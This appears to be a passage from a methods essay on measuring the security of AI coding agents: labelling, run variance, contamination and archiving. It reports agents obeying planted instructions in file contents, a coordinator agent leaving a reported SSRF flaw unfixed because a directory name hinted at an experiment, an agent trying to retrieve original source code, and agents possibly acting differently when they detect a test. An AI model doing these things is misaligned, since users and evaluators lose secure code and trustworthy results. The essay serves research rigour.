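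A laboratory study can avoid some of this confusion by recording the parts of an attack separately: where the planted text came from, whether the model followed it, which permission or approval step should have stopped it, and what happened. The team can then choose a CWE label by the same rule it uses for generated code. CWE-1427 fits well if the harness placed file contents among its own trusted instructions, as Vikunja's did. If the harness clearly marked the text as untrusted and the model still followed it, "unclassified" may be more accurate than a label that places the flaw in the wrong component.

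The record should also name the model, since the same harness may be vulnerable with one model but not with another. The Kiro Web record lists five models that the attack might work with, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5.

### Does a fixed scheme miss new kinds of flaw?

A fixed scheme lets a second team apply the same labels and get the same table. It also stops researchers from looking at the results first and then choosing labels that make a tool look better or worse. But a scheme can include only the flaws that people knew about when they wrote it. CWE-1427, the entry that covers planted instructions, was added in version 4.16 of CWE in November 2024. A team that fixed its catalogue that summer would have had to put planted instructions under a broader entry, such as command injection, or leave them unclassified.

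This is a good reason to revise the labels later, but not to change them during a study. The team can freeze the scheme for its main results and keep the evidence behind each label: the code or transcript, the detector's original message, and each coder's vote. When the catalogue improves, anyone can issue a second set of labels for the same findings:

| Finding | Evidence | Labels 1.0 (CWE 4.15) | Labels 2.0 (CWE 5.0) |
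|---|---|---|---|
| 031 | Harness put file text among its own instructions, and the agent obeyed it | unclassified | CWE-1427 |
| 044 | Visitor's text in an SQL command | CWE-89 | CWE-89 |
| 052 | Unchecked number of items | CWE-1284 | CWE-1284 |

Readers can still compare the original table with older studies, and they can compare the new one with current work. They can see that the label on finding 031 changed because the catalogue did, not because the tool became less secure. Without the original evidence, that finding would stay "unclassified" permanently.

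Relabelling takes time, and a team may be tempted to publish only the set of labels that suits its argument. Publishing both the original and revised labels, with a reason for each change, makes such selective reporting harder. It would also help readers interpret trends. Nobody could use CWE-1427 before November 2024, so a yearly chart of findings with that label would show a rise from zero even if agents had been equally easy to fool all along.

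## How should runs be repeated and compared?

Two teams can use the same detectors and labels and still report different rates, because a coding tool gives different answers to the same request. Before they treat a difference as real, they need to know how much the rate varies across repeated runs of the same setup.

### What a single run can miss

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary between repeated runs. The study ran SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users had reported in open-source projects, ten times with each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a combination, the share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst passes. The spread was no smaller at temperature 0. In one example at that setting,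 two runs on the same problem matched for 93 tokens and then diverged, and only one solved it. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points after a single pass, so some of these may be due to chance.

An average over many tasks hides much of the variation between runs. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, had three open models each write three C++ programs for each of 851 programming tasks. They ran the programs with sanitizers, which report memory errors and overflows as they happen. Each model's rate of flagged programs changed by at most 1.8 percentage points from one set of programs to the next. One run per task can therefore give a fair overall rate if there are hundreds of tasks, but it is almost no evidence about any single task, because a model that writes a safe login page once may write an unsafe one half the time.

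The detector's results can also vary between runs. Mahmud and colleagues ran a proof tool twice with the same settings and got different verdicts on 537 of 8,918 programs. The tool stops after 60 seconds, and how far it gets by then depends on how busy the computer is.

Some newer models may vary less between runs. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on web applications, Claude Fable 5's score had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, compared with about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Three runs give only a rough estimate, and the scores do not measure security. A team should therefore measure this variation on its own tasks, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends, instead of relying on a figure from another benchmark.

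### Why ten runs are not ten times the evidence

Runs of the same task tend to agree, because some tasks nearly always lead to vulnerable code and others almost never do. *AgentLens* (2026), another agent benchmark, repeated an evaluation of 32 test cases five times. Fifteen cases passed every time, one failed every time, and the other 16 varied. Suppose a team runs 100 tasks 10 times each and finds that 400 of the 1,000 programs are vulnerable. If it treats the programs as independent, the 95% margin of error is about 3 percentage points, which is too small when runs of the same task tend to agree.

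The usual correction is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's work on surveys in 1965:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of runs per task and *r* is the correlation between runs of the same task. An *r* of 0 means that two runs of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and an *r* of 1 means that all runs of a task give the same result. With 10 runs and an assumed *r* of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 1,000 programs carry as much information as 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182 independent ones. The margin of error grows by a factor of √5.5, from about 3 percentage points to about 7.

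The table applies the same calculation to other designs, again with a 40% vulnerable rate and an *r* of 0.5.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Programs | Equivalent independent programs | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 198 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 | 5.3 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.0 |

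Going from 10 to 100 runs per task costs ten times as much and barely changes the margin of error. However many times the team repeats a task, the repeats give no more information than 1/*r* independent runs, which is two in this example. The same limit applies when a model judges the same code repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten judgements of the same item on one benchmark gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

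An *r* of 0.5 is a reasonable guess. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured values from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark for general agents, and from 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests finding and combining facts. Neither involves secure code, but the spread in Bjarnason and colleagues' results allows a rough check for coding. If *N* is the number of tasks, *p* the share solved and *s* the standard deviation between passes, then:

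*r* ≈ 1 − *N* × *s*² / (*p* × (1 − *p*))

One agent in the study solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which gives an *r* of about 0.50. The other agents have *r* values from below 0.1 to almost 0.8, partly because ten passes give only a rough estimate of *s*. A team that runs each task at least twice can calculate *r* from its own data.

Adding tasks helps more than adding runs when *r* is well above zero and the claim is about tasks in general, such as "this tool writes insecure login pages 40% of the time". If the claim is only about the tasks in the study, more runs help. For the same 100 tasks run 10 times each, the margin of error for the rate on those tasks is about 2 percentage points, because the choice of tasks no longer adds uncertainty. More runs are also essential for measuring rare events. If an agent leaks no files in 10 runs of an attack, its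 true leak rate could still be as high as 26%. After 100 runs without a leak, the upper limit is about 3%.

Papers should also state what they counted. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a test in which 4 of 328 attack prompts succeeded, with five responses to each prompt. The success rate per prompt is 1.2%. The success rate per response can't be calculated, because the published result did not include the number of successful responses. Dividing the 4 prompts by the 1,640 responses, which gives 0.24%, would be wrong because a prompt can succeed in several of its responses.

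The margins in the table rely on a normal approximation, which *Position* (2025) warns against for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. These margins are good enough for planning with 100 tasks, but the final analysis should use a method suited to small, grouped samples.

### Comparing two conditions on the same tasks

A team comparing two tools or prompts should give both the same tasks, so that hard tasks affect both equally. Only the tasks on which their results differ then provide information about the difference between them.

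The exact McNemar test uses those disagreements. If the two conditions are equally secure, each disagreement is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In Farinha's main BaxBench comparison, all four disagreements favoured the written security requirements:

*p* = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

The factor of 2 allows for a split in either direction. If the requirements had no effect, four disagreements would still all fall on one side with probability 0.125, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Five disagreements in one direction give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a study with fewer than six disagreements cannot reach the threshold. Of Farinha's 59 tasks on DualGauge, 23 became secure with the requirements and 3 became insecure, which gives a *p*-value below 0.001.

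A high *p*-value does not show that two conditions are equal. Farinha calculated that 28 tasks gave only a 14% chance of detecting a 12.5-point change in the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

McNemar's test needs one result per task in each condition. A team with 10 runs per task in each condition should not enter them as 10 separate pairs, since that would again ignore the correlation between runs. It can instead calculate the vulnerable rate for each task under each condition and analyse the 100 differences. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives a formula for the smallest true difference that such a design has an 80% chance of detecting. For large samples, this difference is roughly 2.8 × *s* / √*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. With 100 tasks and a standard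 deviation of 40 points, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 500 tasks.

A single task is a poor basis for ranking tools, even with repeated runs. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had three agents, each with two models, improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. When they compared agents using the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker agent came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. They would have needed roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent to tell them apart.

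### Keeping everything else equal

If a team runs prompt A on Monday and prompt B on Tuesday, an update to the tool on Monday night may contribute to the difference in results, and a statistical test cannot separate that effect from the effect of the prompts. To prevent this, the team can interleave the conditions by running A and B one after the other, in random order, on each task before moving to the next. An update partway through the study then affects both prompts about equally.

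Interleaving can be a problem in security work because a flagged request can change how a provider handles later ones. A run with prompt A could therefore alter the next run with prompt B. The team should check whether fallbacks occur more often after runs of one condition and, if so, leave longer gaps between runs.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared a small model with a larger one by running them on consecutive days instead of interleaving the runs. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Its average was the same to four decimal places in the first and second halves of its runs, so there was no sign of drift during them, but this check could not reveal a change between the two days. Their better evidence is an earlier, smaller experiment in which runs of both models overlapped in time and the gain was similar, at 0.0075. They still could not exclude a change on the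 servers.

The team can check for drift more directly by repeating a small reference set throughout the study, with the same tasks and settings each time. This will catch only large changes. With 10 tasks, 5 runs of each, a vulnerable rate of 40% and an *r* of 0.5, the rate would have to shift by about 19 percentage points for the team to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the number of tokens, tool calls and files read per run may reveal a smaller change sooner, because these measures contain more detail than a yes-or-no verdict.

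Every run should start from an identical copy of the project, in a fresh container, with the same installed packages and no files or memory from earlier runs.

The team also needs a written rule for refusals, timeouts and code that does not build. Mahmud and colleagues excluded responses with no extractable code, which were about 12% of one model's responses and 2% of the other two models'. They acknowledged that this could bias the rates if the model failed more often on difficult tasks. Counting such responses as secure would be worse, since a tool could then improve its score by producing nothing. When the right rule is debatable, a paper can report results under several, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did for runs that broke the task's data rules. Their highest score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695 when they excluded those runs, but the differences between the pairings' averages hardly changed.

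Registering the analysis beforehand stops a team from choosing the rule or measure that gives the most attractive result. The registration should name the main measure, number of runs, exclusions and statistical test, and an outside archive should hold it. Unplanned analyses are still useful if readers can tell they were unplanned. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka list which results they planned, which they explored afterwards and which they added later.

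Removing file names is not enough to hide the condition from whoever judges the code. In Farinha's DualGauge experiment, 42 of the 59 programs written with the security requirements had requirement identifiers in their comments, and none of the programs written without the requirements did. A judge could easily have recognised the condition from those comments. The coding tool should also be unable to detect that it is in an experiment, which is harder to arrange.

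### How surrounding code changed the results

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) shows that results can depend heavily on the starting project. In this ETH Zurich study, agents worked on the same tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the existing code was.

In one experiment, the agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to other finished applications. The researchers made 96 tasks from 24 specifications in four programming frameworks. The neighbouring applications were unrelated to the task, and each had a secure and an insecure version. Every agent did each task three times with secure neighbours, insecure neighbours and none. In the other experiment, the agents filled in a missing piece of a real C or C++ project, with five runs per task. The researchers made 20 pairs of tasks with identical instructions.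 In one task of each pair, similar code elsewhere in the project contained the right safety checks, and in the other it lacked them. The researchers then tested the completed code with an input known to trigger the original vulnerability.

| | Web applications | C and C++ projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 3 | 5 |
| Average gap between secure and insecure surroundings | 7.8 points | 35.4 points |
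| Largest gap | 12.5 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 49 points (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

In the C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%. Two teams could therefore give the same agent the same instructions and publish opposite conclusions because they had stored different versions of the project.

The design supports a causal explanation for the C and C++ result. The researchers checked that their edits to the surrounding code neither removed the target vulnerability nor opened another route to it. The gap was at least 25 points for every agent, which is too large and consistent to be ordinary variation between runs. When asked why they had written the vulnerable code as they did, three of the agents referred to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in about three quarters of cases. This also supports the causal explanation, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment because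 a model's account of its choices may be wrong.

The results for web applications are less certain. Insecure neighbours lowered the share of working and secure programs by only 2.1 to 4.5 percentage points compared with no neighbours. With 288 runs per condition and an *r* of 0.5, chance alone could move one agent's difference by up to about 6 points either way. The share fell for all three agents, which makes a real effect more likely, but the 96 tasks come from only 24 specifications, so they are not independent.

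Prompts changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's style, the gap in the C and C++ tasks widened to between 39 and 55 points. With a general reminder about security, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code every time in secure surroundings but only 68% of the time in insecure ones. Two security prompts could therefore compare differently in a clean project and a flawed one, so a careful study would test them in both.

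### A directory name that revealed the experiment

Contrast Security's *Contaminated by Design* describes a smaller incident in which a name in an agent's surroundings affected its behavior. The company was testing a group of agents on a program with a deliberate server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Three reviewing agents each reported the flaw as critical and described a concrete attack. A coordinating agent then decided to leave the flaw in place, and the repair agent did not fix it.

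In its recorded reasoning, the coordinator called the flaw "intentional per the spec and per the research purpose of the repository". The files were in a directory named "vulnfactory" after the company's internal research project, and the name appeared in file paths throughout the run. After the company renamed the directory "work", the agents repaired the flaws as expected.

If the company had saved only the finished code, it might have reported that coding agents ignore their reviewers. But the account omits the number of runs before and after the change, and the coordinator also mentioned the specification, so the directory name may not have been the only cause. Alternating the two directory names over several tasks, with repeated runs of each, would settle this with little effort.

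Contrast Security recommends giving directories and projects neutral names and checking everything the agent sees in its tools' output. Access keys planted for an attack experiment also need neutral labels, since a key labelled "fake" reveals the test. The company acknowledges that these measures have limits. An agent may still recognise an artificial task from its structure, such as a very short program that nothing else uses. This could bias results in either direction, because an agent that recognises a test may leave flaws in place or be unusually careful.

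### Tasks that have entered the training data

A model's training data may also include the task, or even the answer, which researchers call contamination. A model that reproduces a published fix from its training data can look more secure than it would on new tasks.

Contamination is sometimes extensive. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which are models before their final training, by giving each one a few solved examples and one question and letting it keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced word for word 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a well-known set of short coding tasks, along with their reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. Because these problems were not in the input, the models must have learned them in training.

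The paper also describes an audit that found rules from hidden tests in 23% of Kimi K3.1's attempts at an agent benchmark and in none of its predecessor's. When the researchers repeated the audit with one attempt at each of 63 tasks, they found apparent hidden rules in 9 of Kimi K3.1 Pro's attempts and 1 of its predecessor's. In their comparison of 89 coding tasks with slightly altered versions, Kimi K3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 75.8% to 62.5%. These drops are weaker evidence than copied text, since some altered tasks may be harder.

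None of these benchmarks measures security, but security tasks face the same risk when they come from public vulnerabilities with published fixes. In Sun and colleagues' C and C++ tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in half of its runs. These attempts failed only because the containers had no network access. GLM 5.3, the only model whose reasoning the researchers could read, mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its runs. The code it recalled may have been wrong, and it still wrote less secure code when the surrounding code was insecure.

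Researchers can reduce the problem in several ways. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), a benchmark with 145 tasks based on known vulnerabilities, removes the project's commit history, flags answers that nearly copy the original code, and includes versions of 40 tasks rewritten without changing their meaning. It also reports results separately for 19 tasks from 2024 or later, though a model trained in 2026 may well have seen those too. *JavaVulBench* (2026) handles dates better by separating vulnerabilities published before and after each model's training cutoff.

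Repeated runs can also help identify memorised solutions. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes that a model which has memorised a solution will reproduce it in every fresh session, while one that works the answer out will give varying answers. Identical answers justify a closer look but don't prove memorisation, because an easy task may have one obvious solution.

Contamination distorts comparisons between models most, because one model's training data may include the tasks while the other's does not. It matters less when a team compares two prompts on the same model, because the training data is the same for both. Even then, a model that has memorised a secure solution may produce it under both prompts and hide a real difference between them.

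### What more precision costs

For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task depends on the cost of preparing a task compared with the cost of a run:

best *m* = √((cost of a task / cost of a run) × (1 − *r*) / *r*)

Farinha's main BaxBench experiment cost $32.97 for 84 programs, or about $0.39 each. If writing a new task takes $40 of someone's time and *r* is 0.5, the formula gives about 10 runs per task. The extra runs add little information, but they are cheap enough to be worth making. If the tasks already exist, preparing one costs almost nothing, so it is better to use as many different tasks as possible, with one or two runs of each.

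The choice of agent can make runs much more expensive. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that the same job with the same model cost $0.08 a run with one agent and $1.86 with Claude Code, mainly because the agents differed in how much of their input the provider could reuse from its cache. Comparing two agents with 113 runs each would cost about $18 in total at the lower price and $420 at the higher.

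Common practice falls well below that number. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), a paper on affordable comparisons of coding agents, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard requires at least five trials per task. Angermeir and colleagues chose 30 runs as a compromise. Either number may be enough, depending on the number of tasks and the size of the difference. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point improvement on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 passes with each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of passes needed, so a team should decide before it starts what the smallest difference is that would affect someone's choice of tool.

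## What can outsiders still check after the tool has changed?

The tool has often changed by the time a second team tries to check a published result, so the team has to rely on what the original researchers stored. Andročec's study of 400 web applications is a good test of how much can be checked this way, because it is recent and unusually well documented.

### An experiment with 400 applications

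Andročec tested whether a paragraph of security requirements in the prompt changes what coding agents build. The study used 100 specifications (46 for Node.js, 39 for Python and 15 for PHP), ranging from single-purpose utilities to platforms with several user roles. Claude Code and Codex each built every specification twice, once from a neutral prompt and once from the same prompt with the security paragraph added. The paragraph was identical in all 200 prompts that included it and asked for parameterized queries, hashed passwords, secure session cookies and similar protections.

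Before generating any code, Andročec froze the catalogue of specifications with a file of SHA-256 hashes. Each application came from a clean session, and an append-only log recorded the commands. Nobody edited the code afterwards. The same scanners, on default settings, checked all 400 applications. Some analyzed the code, some looked up the outside packages it used, and others probed the running application.

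| | Neutral prompt | With security paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 4,019 | 2,702 |
| Packages declared per application, Claude Code | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| Packages declared per application, Codex | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| High-severity findings in the application's own code | 103 | 54 |
| High-severity advisories about packages | 198 | 344 |

The security paragraph reduced the number of findings by a third, with similar results for both tools. It also roughly doubled the number of packages, partly because the agents treated the requirements as features to build. Of the 46 Node.js specifications, 20 involved no users or accounts, and these produced 38 comparable pairs. The agent still added a login or session package in 36 of the pairs when the prompt contained the security paragraph, and in 17 when it did not.

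The rise in high-severity advisories comes from the larger number of packages. Comparable Node.js applications had 0.40 such advisories per declared package with the paragraph and 0.49 without it. All the high-severity advisories concern Node.js, because the Python scanner gave no severities. The findings are scanner reports, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit them.

When an application failed to build, Andročec's rule allowed only generating it again in an empty folder, although 14 applications with genuine defects stayed in the data. The paper does not report the number of repeated generations. If one prompt led to more build failures than the other, replacing the failed applications could have hidden part of the difference between the prompts. A second team could count the replacements in the command log.

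### Which parts can a second team repeat?

Andročec's data statement lists the 400 applications, the specifications and the prompts as available in a public GitHub repository. It does not mention the command log, the raw scanner reports or transcripts of the agents' work, although the repository may contain more than the statement lists. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), a pilot with twelve applications, has a longer list that includes the scanner reports and the command log but not full transcripts.

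**A re-analysis** is possible from the stored code, but most of the findings depend on something else as well:

| Source of the findings | Findings | What a second team needs besides the code |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis of the application's own code | 1,007 (15%) | The same scanner versions and rules |
| Advisories about packages | 1,471 (22%) | The same package versions, and the advisory databases as they were |
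| Scans of the running application | 4,243 (63%) | An application that still builds and starts, and the same scanner versions |

Andročec used fixed scanner versions but does not list them in the paper. The pilot lists most of its versions, such as Bandit 1.9.4 and Semgrep 1.163.0, and these would be a reasonable first guess for the ones Andročec used.

The advisories are the hardest part to recover. The databases grow as people report new flaws, so the same application will probably have more findings next year. The package versions may change too, because the manifest, which lists the packages an application needs, often allows a range of versions. The applications written with the security paragraph declare twice as many packages as those written with the other prompt, so they would probably gain more findings from new advisories, and the reduction of a third could shrink even though the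 code had not changed.

The two studies show an unexplained difference of this kind. In the pilot, Claude Code wrote eight Python applications, and the scanners found no known vulnerability in any of their packages. In the larger study, the 156 Python applications had 676 advisories, more than four each on average. The agents may have chosen different packages, or people may have published new advisories between the two scans. Dated scanner reports from both studies could show which explanation is right.

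An exact rerun may not be possible. Codex stayed at version 0.140.0, but Claude Code moved through ten releases, from 2.1.169 to 2.1.186. Andročec generated the two applications in each pair back to back, so both came from the same version in 196 of the 200 pairs. The four exceptions must all be among Claude Code's 100 pairs, since Codex never changed. This design protects the comparison between prompts well, but a second team would still need to know which release produced each application. The paper also does not report the agents' reasoning effort.

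Even a perfect rerun could not confirm the result for a single application, because the larger study ran each condition only once and nobody knows how much each result varies between runs. Andročec had planned at least five runs per condition after the pilot. The average over all specifications is a better target for a rerun. For Claude Code, the 95% interval for the reduction in findings runs from 29% to 40%. A second estimate of the same precision could fall outside that range up to about one time in six by chance alone.

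A replication needs only the specifications and prompts, so it will remain possible after both tools have changed. Rerunning the 100 specifications with a modified prompt could also test a new claim. Among the Node.js applications written with the security paragraph, 67 used at least one package that compiles extra code during installation, and these averaged 5.1 high-severity advisories each. Another 12 used only alternatives without that step and had no high-severity advisories. Andročec predicts that naming those alternatives in the prompt would remove nearly all of them.

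A replication could also add a harmless paragraph of the same length as the security paragraph. If it reduced the findings just as much, the cause would be the longer prompt, not the security advice.

### What artefact badges guarantee

Many conferences award ACM's badges for artefacts, which are separate from its badges for confirmed results. "Artifacts Available" means the files are in a permanent public archive. "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" means reviewers found the files complete, working and documented well enough for others to build on. Neither badge means anyone has obtained the paper's results again.

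Angermeir and colleagues checked the "reusable" badges on 2024 papers about a year after the conferences awarded them. The team counts 16 papers with this badge, and the packages for eight of them did not meet ACM's requirements: four were incomplete, three did not work and one had too little documentation. However, the team's figures for the two conferences add up to 15 papers, not 16. One of the three papers with only the "available" badge had lost its files because the repository had expired.

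The team could not determine whether the reviewers had been too lenient or the packages had stopped working later. A preliminary check showed that most of the packages had not changed since 2024. A file missing from an unchanged package was probably missing when the reviewers looked, so lenient review is the more likely explanation for the four incomplete packages. The three that did not work are harder to explain, because unchanged code can fail when a provider withdraws a model or a library changes.

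### Conference rules and closed models

USENIX has some of the strictest artefact-sharing rules among security conferences. Its 2027 symposium will accept a paper only if every artefact that can be public is public. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* for 2026 requires an appendix that lists the artefacts and justifies any omission, and authors must put the files online no later than three days after submission. IEEE S&P strongly encouraged sharing in 2026, and NDSS let authors choose whether to submit artefacts.

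The software engineering conferences are more lenient. ICSE's 2027 *Call for Papers* makes sharing the default and asks authors to justify exceptions. But ICSE's *Open science policies* ask reviewers to trust any reason for not sharing and not to let missing data influence their reviews, so the request for a justification has little force. FSE's 2026 *Open science policy* encourages sharing and asks for a data availability statement.

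The mandatory checks cover only whether the files are available. At USENIX and CCS, authors can choose whether reviewers also test that the files work and reproduce the published results.

Conference rules on sharing research artifacts fit hosted models badly. USENIX and CCS accept licensing restrictions as a reason for not sharing. IEEE S&P lets authors include proprietary models in the material reviewers examine. ICSE's *Call for Artifacts Submissions* lets authors leave out proprietary parts if they explain how to obtain them, and asks them to document any reliance on outside services. These rules suit authors who have a file but cannot publish it. Researchers who test Claude Code never have the model, and instructions for obtaining it become useless once Anthropic retires it, so a paper could follow every rule and its experiment could still be impossible to rerun.

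USENIX's separate guidance for machine learning papers covers their scope and the attackers they consider, but not closed models. Conferences could fix much of the problem by requiring a transcript of every run, with secrets removed, because authors can keep transcripts even if the model becomes unavailable.

Researchers also need somewhere to publish replications. USENIX no longer accepts replication papers for 2027. ICSE will award a badge to an older ICSE paper if someone has confirmed its results in a peer-reviewed publication.

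### Permanent archives

The owner of a GitHub repository can change or delete it at any time, so USENIX does not accept GitHub as an archive, and ICSE generally doesn't either. Both recommend services such as Zenodo, which store each version permanently and give it a DOI, a lasting identifier. Andročec's 400 applications would need a copy in such an archive to meet either conference's rules.

Authors should cite the DOI of the exact version they analysed, because a re-analysis has to start from the files behind the published numbers. Zenodo also provides a general DOI that leads to the latest version, which is convenient for someone who wants the corrected code. USENIX's *Submission instructions* recommend this general DOI for artefacts that may change during further review. Archives can permanently store sensitive files, such as transcripts of successful attacks, while restricting access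 to them.

A good archive for Andročec's study would include the exact package versions, the scanner reports and a dated copy of the advisory databases, if their licences allow it. A second team could use these to repeat nearly all of the analysis, but the archive could not preserve Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue in *Living Artifacts Enabling Vertical Progress in Cybersecurity Research* that artefact evaluation has made artefacts better and easier to find but has not led to more reuse. They propose artefacts that run on public research computers and that other teams can extend in numbered versions. In studies of coding tools, such artefacts could keep the tasks and detectors working for the next replication, although the original tool would still be missing.

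### Replaying stored responses

If a team has saved every model response, a second team can replay a run without the model. The second team starts the original harness in a copy of the project and connects it to a small program instead of the provider's server. When the harness sends a request, the program finds the matching request in the log and returns the stored response. The harness then carries out the same tool calls, and the second team can check whether those calls produce the same files.

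Replaying the transcript shows whether it accounts for the frozen outputs. Outsiders can also use the replay to look for effects that the first team didn't record, such as network connections. If a request differs from the one in the log, perhaps because a test printed a different result, the replay program can stop and show where the two runs diverge. Small differences such as a date or a temporary folder name would also cause a mismatch, so the team has to decide beforehand which ones to ignore.

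Replay can answer only questions about the recorded run. Suppose an agent read a private file and then sent it to an outside address. A second team could replay the attack with a stricter sandbox and see whether the sandbox blocks the first forbidden action. But the model never received the resulting error message during the recorded run, so the log cannot show whether the model would have given up or tried another way. Replaying a run 100 times also does not show how much the tool's answers vary. Replaying Andročec's study would require transcripts that its data statement does not list.

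### An open-weight model as a control

Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep using it after the provider withdraws it. Angermeir and colleagues suggest comparing commercial models with open ones in case the commercial models are withdrawn, but they did not test whether this makes studies easier to repeat. About half of the 85 papers they reviewed included no such comparison.

An open model is most useful as a control. Suppose that a team measures the rate of insecure login pages for a commercial tool and an open model, and a second team repeats both measurements a year later. The second team might get either of these results:

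| | First study | Repetition A | Repetition B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | 45% | 44% | 28% |
| Commercial tool | 30% | 15% | 15% |

The commercial tool's rate falls by the same amount in repetitions A and B, so only the open model's rate distinguishes them. In repetition A, the open model's rate has hardly changed, so the second team's tasks and detectors probably work like the originals, and the fall likely comes from the commercial tool. In repetition B, the open model's rate has also fallen, although the model is the same. The likely cause is something the two measurements share, such as a newer version of CodeQL.

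The open model works as a control only if the second team uses the same weights, harness and settings, and does enough runs to rule out chance. Large models also need expensive hardware, and renting access to a hosted model does not give the same protection as keeping a copy, because the host can change its setup.

The open model's result does not apply to the commercial tool. If the open model writes insecure pages 45% of the time, that is no evidence that Claude Code does. Even a difference between prompts may not appear in the commercial tool, because models respond differently to the same instructions.

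### Old snapshots and research access

Providers could do more than researchers to keep studies reproducible, because only they have the models. If a provider keeps a snapshot available, a second team can rerun a study that called the model directly. A study of a coding tool also depends on the tool's harness and safeguards, so keeping Opus 4.8 available would preserve only part of Andročec's experiment, though an important part.

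Outsiders also have to trust that the snapshot has not changed. OpenAI promises that its dated versions are stable, but Angermeir and colleagues could not test this because too few of the original studies specified one. Researchers could check for large changes by repeating a reference set of tasks every month.

Research access to retired models, such as the program Anthropic runs for some older versions of Claude, costs a provider less than keeping every model available to everyone. But the provider decides who can check a result. It may refuse an applicant for good reasons, such as a risk of misuse, but it also has an interest in how its products perform. Published criteria and an independent panel would make the decisions easier to trust. A provider that has kept a model's weights could also bring it back for a few weeks at announced times, so several teams could rerun their studies together.

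### Should researchers study closed tools at all?

Angermeir and colleagues warn that studies of commercial models may become "time-bound artefacts" instead of adding to lasting knowledge. If a result cannot be reproduced a year later, researchers cannot build on it and may not be able to find out whether it was ever right. Two of their repetitions gave lower scores than the original papers on some tasks, so they reject the argument that models improve and old results therefore show at least the minimum that newer models can do.

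Closed tools are worth studying because developers use them. A study of an open model can't show what Copilot or Claude Code adds to real projects, and if researchers refused to measure those tools, their makers would be the main source of information about their security. Nobody can use the 2021 version of Copilot any more, but a login page it wrote may still be running, so a measurement from that year can help a company decide which old code to review first.

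The second argument is stronger for claims about a particular tool at a particular time. "Claude Code with Opus 4.8 wrote applications with this many findings in 2026" is useful as a dated observation, and better archives would let others check it. A claim that security paragraphs make generated code safer is meant to stay true as tools change, so it needs support from more than one version of a product. Andročec's result has some support, because the paragraph reduced findings by 35% with Claude Code and 31% with Codex. But if the next versions add the same protections by default, the paragraph will make much less difference.
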